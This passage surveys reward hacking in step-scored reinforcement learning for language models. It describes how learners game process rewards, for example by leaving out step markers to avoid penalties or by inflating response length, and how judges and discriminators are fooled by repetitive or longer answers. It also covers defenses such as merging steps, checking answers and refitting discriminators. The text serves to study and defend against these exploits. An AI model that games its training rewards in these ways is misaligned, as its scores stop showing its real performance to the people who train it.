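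*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score progress by comparing partial solutions with a reference solution. A new step begins wherever the learner writes "###", and each step's advantage is its score minus the previous step's score. The first step's advantage is its score minus the final step's score. The advantages in a response therefore add up to zero however many steps it has, which removes the reward for adding steps. But a response without any "###" is a single step with an advantage of zero, so the learner can avoid the penalty for a bad solution by leaving out the markers.

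The researchers also scored whole responses with the same judge. After a further round of training on correct answers, the step-scored version averaged 51.3% on four math benchmarks and the whole-response version averaged 51.9%. Response length stayed stable with whole-response scores, but with step scores it grew steadily until many responses reached the limit, then fell sharply.

A designer can also limit the learner's control over where units begin and end. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) merges neighboring steps that get the same verdict into one "thought" with one reward, so a run of repeated good steps earns no more than a single one. Cutting the text at fixed lengths limits the learner's control further, but it lowered accuracy in the Generative Adversarial Reasoner.

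Checking the final answers to some of the problems also helps. When Cheng and colleagues did this for a tenth of the problems, together with the minimum rule, the meaningless short responses disappeared and the average score rose from 49.3 to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one contest, so the evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for improvement. Checking answers doesn't prevent every failure. In a run with doubled step rewards, the checker accepted some long, repetitive solutions that happened to end with the correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

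### Defenses for turns and trajectories

Comparing alternative turns from the same history removes most of the policy's incentive to change the number of turns. The policy may still find individual turns that the scorer overrates. Choudhury keeps each new policy close to the previous one and retrains the PRM on fresh attempts, which allowed success to rise again after it had leveled off.

He also tried mixing the PRM's targets half and half with the advantage of an older policy that succeeded 65% of the time. With 10,000 attempts and no mixing, success fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. With mixing, it rose steadily to 82%. But the older policy's values came from another 70,000 attempts, so the extra data may explain much of the improvement.

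A trajectory discriminator gives one score per attempt, so the learner can't collect more scores by adding turns. It can still change that score through length if the discriminator uses length to tell expert from learner, as GAD's learner did by writing longer and longer answers for a frozen discriminator. Continuing to train the discriminator stopped this in GAD, and PARED's results support both refitting the classifier and removing length from its input. VARL has a checker that gives a failed response no reward, however much it looks like an expert's. All three tests used single responses, so the learner had no turns to add or skip.
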